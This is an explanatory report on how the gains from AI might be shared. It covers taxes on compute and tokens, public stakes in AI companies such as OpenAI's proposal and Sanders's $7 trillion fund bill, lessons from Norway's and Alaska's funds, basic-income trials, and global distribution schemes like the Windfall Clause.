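AI rents may also be temporary or easy to move. In the economic model used in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition drives the net return on AI to zero unless the owner of an AI model can keep charging more than its costs. A robot tax or corporate tax therefore raises little revenue in the long run without that markup. If the owner can sustain the markup, the rent comes from intellectual property, which can be moved regardless of where the servers are.

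### Taxing computing power or AI output

A tax on chips or data centres raises the cost of investing in AI, so Korinek and Lockwood consider it a poor source of revenue while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They prefer a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which providers measure AI use, as long as only final consumers pay it. If businesses paid it too, it would raise the cost of everything they made with AI. A value-added tax with exemptions for business use would avoid this. The tax also needs to be a percentage of the price, because a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% when a million tokens cost $10 but 100% when they cost $1.

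The best argument for taxing business use of AI is that it could protect workers. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in which a tax on labour-replacing technology steers firms towards tools that make workers more productive. This effect disappears once labour has lost most of its value. The effect on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that taxes on capital such as computing power and robots reduce inequality in the short run if the revenue is shared equally among everyone. The reduction is smaller if the revenue subsidises wages, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI.

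Gale called Bill Gates's proposal for a robot tax "a really bad idea". He could not say what would count as a robot, since a washing machine also saves labour, and he saw no sense in taxing investment that other policies subsidise.

Korinek and Lockwood reverse their advice for a more distant economy in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. They would then tax AI capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model, because consumption taxes would not apply to most of the output.

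*Public finance in the age of AI* presents public shareholding as a useful form of insurance. If AI displaces workers, tax revenue from wages falls while AI shares probably rise. If AI stalls, the shares do poorly, but taxes on wages still fund the government. A state that buys shares at the market price gets this protection without taking anything from their owners. Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the paper.

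### What the companies and the White House have offered

OpenAI first proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would donate shares to the fund, so the government would pay nothing.

On 5 June, President Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner of the companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. In early July, the *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, with other AI developers handing over similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the other developers had indicated they would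 take part.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has emphasised taxes more. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He also mentioned accounts that would give everyone some capital. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites both companies' support for public wealth funds as an endorsement of his idea, though neither had proposed giving up half its shares or control of its board.

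### A stake as protection for the company

The FT described OpenAI's offer as an attempt to "clear political obstacles". In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one speaker suggested that Altman might want Trump's friendship or government contracts. These motives are compatible with a sincere wish to share the gains, but they affect what the public gets for its goodwill.

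Shareholders might agree to a 5% gift because it would cost them a tenth of what a 50% transfer would. By a rough calculation, they would break even if the gift lowered the chance of such a transfer by about ten percentage points, before counting any lighter regulation or new contracts. If those benefits are large, the public could receive shares worth $63 billion but lose more than that through weaker rules.

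### A state that owns the companies it regulates

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government with shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $6 billion, which matters little to the federal budget. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund, which payments to citizens would depend on, would lose $700 billion. His office argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. The government would lose no money of its own, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would receive less because Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year.

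The government already has a financial interest in companies' profits, because it taxes them at 21%. This is a fair reply to the concern that owning stock would create a conflict of interest, if the stake is small and carries no votes. The reply is weaker for a large stake in a few specific companies, because officials could favour them over rivals when awarding contracts or approving exports.

Sanders wants the public to own shares partly so that it can have control over the companies. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors it chose could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests. With half the votes, the fund could block decisions but not pass them alone.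 Altman, by contrast, wants citizens to own shares so that they will want companies to succeed. If people come to depend on dividends, they may well press the commission to protect the share price.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued for another route to public influence, in which public institutions build and run their own AI models. These would give people an alternative to corporate products but wouldn't give the state a share in corporate profits. They would raise little revenue, and judging by Anthropic's $630 billion of computing contracts, competing with the leading developers would be very expensive. A public model could still be useful for government services without matching the most capable systems.

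### Legal limits and the position after the midterms

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Sanders bill calls its transfer an excise tax, and Congress has wide power to tax. But requiring a company to hand over half of its shares, along with votes and board seats, looks more like a taking than an ordinary tax does. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill on constitutional grounds.

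Altman's land tax faces a different obstacle: the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, and a land tax is the standard example of a direct tax. A state with 10% of the people would owe 10% of the total, whatever its land was worth. The constitutional amendment he wants for the tax rates would also have to remove this rule.

Voluntary deals are legally easier. According to the American Action Forum, the Trump administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, partly under laws on defence production and semiconductor subsidies and partly by converting government loans. The government's stakes include 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

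The Sanders bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, with no sign of early passage, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Sanders will then have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. A Democratic committee chair could give it a hearing, but to become law the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

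A negotiated gift of shares therefore looks more likely than a compulsory transfer while Trump is in office. The White House had released no details of its own plan as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI's next public step, announced in August in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), was to give grants to 14 independent research projects on economic opportunity and resilience.

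## Holding the money and paying it out

A public body that receives cash or shares from AI companies can hand out all the money at once, or keep it invested and spend only the return. Suppose Sanders's fund reached the $7 trillion his office expects. If it could sell everything at that price, each of 340 million Americans would get about $20,600, once. If it kept the capital and paid out 4% a year, each would get about $820 a year. The annual payments would take 25 years to add up to the lump sum, but they would continue after that, and people born too late for the lump sum would also receive them.

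A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year can maintain its real value only if it earns about 4% a year after inflation. If it earned 2%, the fund and its payments would lose half their real value in about 33 years.

Countries with oil save part of the revenue because the oil will run out and later generations should get some of the money. That argument is weaker for AI, because if the technology makes people in 2060 much richer than people today, it is hard to ask someone who loses a job in 2027 to wait for their sake. A better reason to keep AI shares is that they would probably rise in value as workers lost income, providing the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

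### Norway saves abroad and spends the return

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global took its first deposit in 1996. The state pays in the petroleum revenue it doesn't need for the year's budget and withdraws money when that revenue falls short. By June 2026 it had paid in 6,285 billion kroner and withdrawn 687 billion, according to *The investments* (2026), the half-year report of the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management. Investment returns had added 15,210 billion, more than twice what the state had paid in. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) puts the fund's value on 30 September at 22,014 billion kroner, or about 3.9 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

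The fund invests only outside Norway. If the government spent all the oil money at home as it came in, it would push up Norwegian wages and prices, and other exporters would struggle to compete. Foreign investments also give some protection against a slump at home, because they can hold their value when Norwegian tax revenue falls.

Each year the government transfers around 3% of the fund's value at the end of the previous year, a rate the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes as the fund's expected long-term real return. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) uses 2.7% this year, or 579 billion kroner. For 2027 the government has proposed 608.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The money goes into the general budget, not to individual Norwegians. In *The Finance Speech* (2026), the fund's chief executive,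 Nicolai Tangen, says it covers a quarter of that budget, roughly as much as Norway spends on hospitals, the armed forces, transport, higher education and research combined.

Since 1998 Norway's fund has earned about 4.5% a year after inflation and costs. Tangen attributes its exceptional returns on shares largely to luck. He also recalls an earlier fund, the State Reserve Fund, which Norway set up in 1904. It bought British, French and German government bonds because investors thought no asset could be safer. That fund lost much of its value after the First World War began, and Norway closed it in 1925.

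### Alaska pays a dividend and argues about its size

Alaska made its first deposit in the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1977 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has earned $114.5 billion over its lifetime, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). It has paid out $51.4 billion of that in dividends and support for state services, and kept the rest.

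The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, but the state can't spend most of it. The audited total includes $59.4 billion of permanent savings and $14.4 billion of unrealised gains on them (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026). Legislators can spend only from a separate earnings reserve, which held $4.0 billion for the next yearly transfer and another $10.6 billion of realised earnings. Without new earnings, the $10.6 billion would cover fewer than three more $4.0 billion transfers.

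The dividend competes with public services for this money. James Brooks of the *Alaska Beacon* reports that the fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when legislators facing budget shortfalls began choosing the amount themselves. The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it.

In the 2026 budget, Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the full formula dividend of about $3,650 per person. According to the Juneau Independent, this would have created a $1.5 billion deficit and used more than half of the state's budget reserve. The House passed a $1,500 dividend and the Senate passed $1,000. The Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget* reports that negotiators settled on a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment, which the House approved in May. If 620,000 people qualify, the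 governor's dividend would have cost $2.3 billion, more than half of a $4.0 billion transfer, while the $1,000 dividend costs about $0.6 billion.

Altman worries that people would keep voting themselves larger payments from his American Equity Fund. Brooks finds some support for that, since Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. But Alaska's larger problem has been that legislators cut the dividend well below the formula to pay for services. The $1,000 payment matches the previous year's, which was the lowest ever after inflation. Anyone who wants an AI dividend to last would have to protect it from being cut to fund the state's other needs, as well as from voters who want larger payments.

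### Where AI differs from oil

Norway's offshore oil belongs to the state before any company pumps it, and so does the oil under Alaska's state land. Both governments can charge for access, and an oil field can't move abroad. AI companies already have owners, so a government has to buy their shares, tax them or rely on donations. It therefore faces legal and political fights over ownership before it has any money to save.

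A fund that receives AI shares starts with most of its money in one industry, whereas a government that sells oil receives cash it can spread over thousands of companies. Even Norway's fund is fairly exposed to that one industry, since technology companies made up 32% of its shares in June, or about 23% of the whole fund.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* includes an "AI correction" scenario, in which spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. The fund's shares lose 53% of their value, its bonds gain 10%, and the whole fund loses 35%. A fund holding only AI shares would have no bonds to soften the fall, and its shares would probably drop more than the overall market. Even a 53% fall would cut a $7 trillion fund's yearly payment from about $820 to less than $390.

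The fund could reduce this risk by gradually selling AI shares and buying a broad mix of domestic and foreign investments. It would then benefit even if competition among AI firms shifted the profits to the businesses that use AI. But selling shares means giving up the votes that Sanders wants the public to have, and sales by an owner of half the industry would push share prices down. A fund given a 5% stake without votes could diversify much more easily.

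### What each person would receive

Scott Stanford's op-ed in The Information, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, criticizes the current US proposals for leaving shares with the government without explaining how citizens would receive any money from them.

The table divides each sum equally among 340 million Americans of all ages, or among 10 billion people, roughly the world population expected in 2060. The two funds keep their capital and pay out 4% a year. The levy and the Windfall Clause pay out everything they collect in a year. The figures leave out running costs and any tax on the payments.

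| Plan | Paid out in a year | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, at $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 | $28 |
| OpenAI's 5% stake, at $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 | $0.17 |
| Altman's levy, after ten years | $3.375 trillion | $9,900 | $340 |
| Windfall Clause, one firm with a $5 trillion profit | $488 billion | $1,400 | $49 |

The first row depends on a valuation that may be too high. A half stake in each of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI was worth about $3.3 trillion in total in November, which would pay about $390 per person.

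The OpenAI row uses the company's June valuation. At the November valuation, the stake would pay about $7 a year. If the government instead sold the stake and divided the money among about 133 million households, each would get $320 at the June valuation or $470 at the November one.

Altman puts the payment at $13,500 for each of 250 million adults, which falls to $9,900 per person if children are included. If the levy lowered asset values by a third, each adult would get about $10,700. Part of the payment would be in shares, which recipients would have to sell before they could spend that part. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments. Without that rule, someone in debt could sell a lifetime of dividends for a small sum today.

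The Windfall Clause figure is in 2010 dollars. In most years under the clause, the payment would probably be nothing.

### A dividend varies, a basic income doesn't

A dividend rises and falls with the fund or levy that pays for it, whereas a basic income guarantees a minimum payment, so someone else has to cover any shortfall in a bad year.

A fund can smooth its dividend by paying a percentage of its average value over several years. With a five-year average, a 53% crash would cut the $820 payment by only 11% in the first year. But if prices stayed low, the payment would still fall below $390 by the fifth year.

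If the fund had to keep paying $820, it would pay out 8.5% of its remaining value in the first year after the crash. Even with a 4% real return from then on, it would run out in about 16 years. The government could top up the payments from taxes instead, but a crash would probably reduce tax revenue too. Tangen considers a repeat of the 1929 crash, in which Norway's fund loses at least 80% of the value of its shares. Under the 3% rule, yearly spending would fall from 579 billion kroner to about 290 billion, while unemployment could raise the cost of benefits.

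Cost is a larger obstacle. A basic income of $1,000 a month for 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year. To cover that, a fund that paid out 4% a year would need $75 trillion, more than ten times what Sanders's office expects his fund to hold. An income that people could live on would therefore have to come mainly from taxes.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs propose starting with a small basic income that grows as labour's share of income falls. The government would not have to predict when or whether AI will replace workers, and would have a working payment system before many people depended on it.

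In one possible version, workers receive 60% of a $30 trillion national income, and the government starts by paying everyone $500 a year, which costs $170 billion. For every percentage point the labour share then falls, the government adds 0.5% of national income to the payments. If the labour share fell to 50% and national income stayed the same, the government would add $1.5 trillion a year, raising each person's annual payment to about $4,900.

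The labour share is an imperfect trigger. It can fall while pay rises, so the basic income would grow even though workers were better off. In a recession, profits can fall faster than wages, which raises the labour share and would shrink the basic income just as people lost their jobs. A formula that also included employment and typical pay would track need better, but it would give politicians more to disagree about.

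### What people do with cash

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois with 3,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and gave the rest, the comparison group, $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reported that those on $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, roughly an eighth of what they were given. A later revision put the fall in participation at about 4 points. The recipients used much of the extra time for leisure, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs.

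Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied Alaska's dividend in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They attribute the lack of an overall effect to residents spending the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any reduction in work. Alaskans all get the money and expect it to continue, conditions a short trial can't reproduce. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars a year, too little for most people to give up a job.

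The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in 295 Kenyan villages. Adults in 44 villages receive about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same monthly amount for two years, and those in 71 received a lump sum of about $500. The other 100 villages received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues reported the early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). After about two years, people who received cash were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage work into businesses of their own. The lump sum did more for new businesses than two years of monthly payments. People promised 12 years of payments also did better than those promised two, even though both groups had received the same amount by then. A reliable promise of future payments seems to have value of its own, which is a reason to protect an AI dividend from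 yearly budget fights.

None of these studies tested payments in an economy with little paid work. The cash was a supplement, and recipients who wanted a job could look for one. In a heavily automated economy, the payment might be most of a person's income. Everyone would receive it at the same time, so rents could rise wherever housing was scarce. The money would also have to come from the economy it was paid into, whereas donors funded the trials in Kenya and the United States.

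Working hours might also matter less in such an economy. Korinek and Juelfs argue that as machines produce more of society's income, a government that wanted to maximise wellbeing would let people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. It would then matter more whether people could find structure, company and purpose without a job. Giving people extra cash for three years provides little evidence about that, since most of them expect to keep working.

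### Who counts

National funds pay citizens or residents, but AI companies sell their products worldwide and may displace workers anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues treat global distribution as the sensible default for the Windfall Clause and set out tests for the body that receives the money. It should be effective, doing as much good as possible with each dollar; accountable, so that outsiders can stop its managers from serving narrow interests; and legitimate, which requires giving the people it serves some say. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the system to be acceptable to firms, since no firm has to sign.

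O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible systems. In one, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to projects with strong evidence behind them. This is probably the most effective of the three. Split equally, $488 billion comes to $49 per person, but the same money would give the poorest 800 million people about $610 each, more than half a year's income for someone living on $3 a day. Voters in richer countries might object to getting nothing, so the paper suggests that every country could get a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. It would also bar managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, and give an outside party a contractual right to sue if the fund neglected its purpose.

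The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. Equal treatment gives it a strong claim to legitimacy, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. Paying them would be difficult because billions of people would need a verified identity and a cheap way to receive $49, and a $5 transfer fee would take about a tenth of that. O'Keefe and colleagues would set up trusts in several countries to guard against seizure by a government, and would cut off payments to any trust that became corrupted. The trust might also buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the pledged money to investors and make the pledge more attractive to them.

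The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to use AI for widely accepted aims, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. An oversight body would choose the teams. Signatory firms would gain good publicity for AI, but the teams might spend the money on those firms' own products. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a firm deduct donated services from what it owes, but only if a team had asked for them.

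Until a global system exists, countries without leading AI developers have to bargain with whatever they control. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private value. Grid connections give Britain some leverage. Byrne reports that 315 data centre projects have applied for one, although some applications may be speculative, and that firms such as Microsoft face waits until 2033. Britain could ask for something in return for a connection, somewhat as governments do for oil licences, but a company can build in another country if Britain asks for too much.

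Byrne also hopes a public stake would make people more willing to use AI. In a May poll he cites, only 7% of the British public expected AI's benefits to be shared fairly. Both this plan and South Korea's version, a "citizen dividend", are national, so someone in a poor country with no AI companies and no sought-after sites for data centres would get nothing from either.
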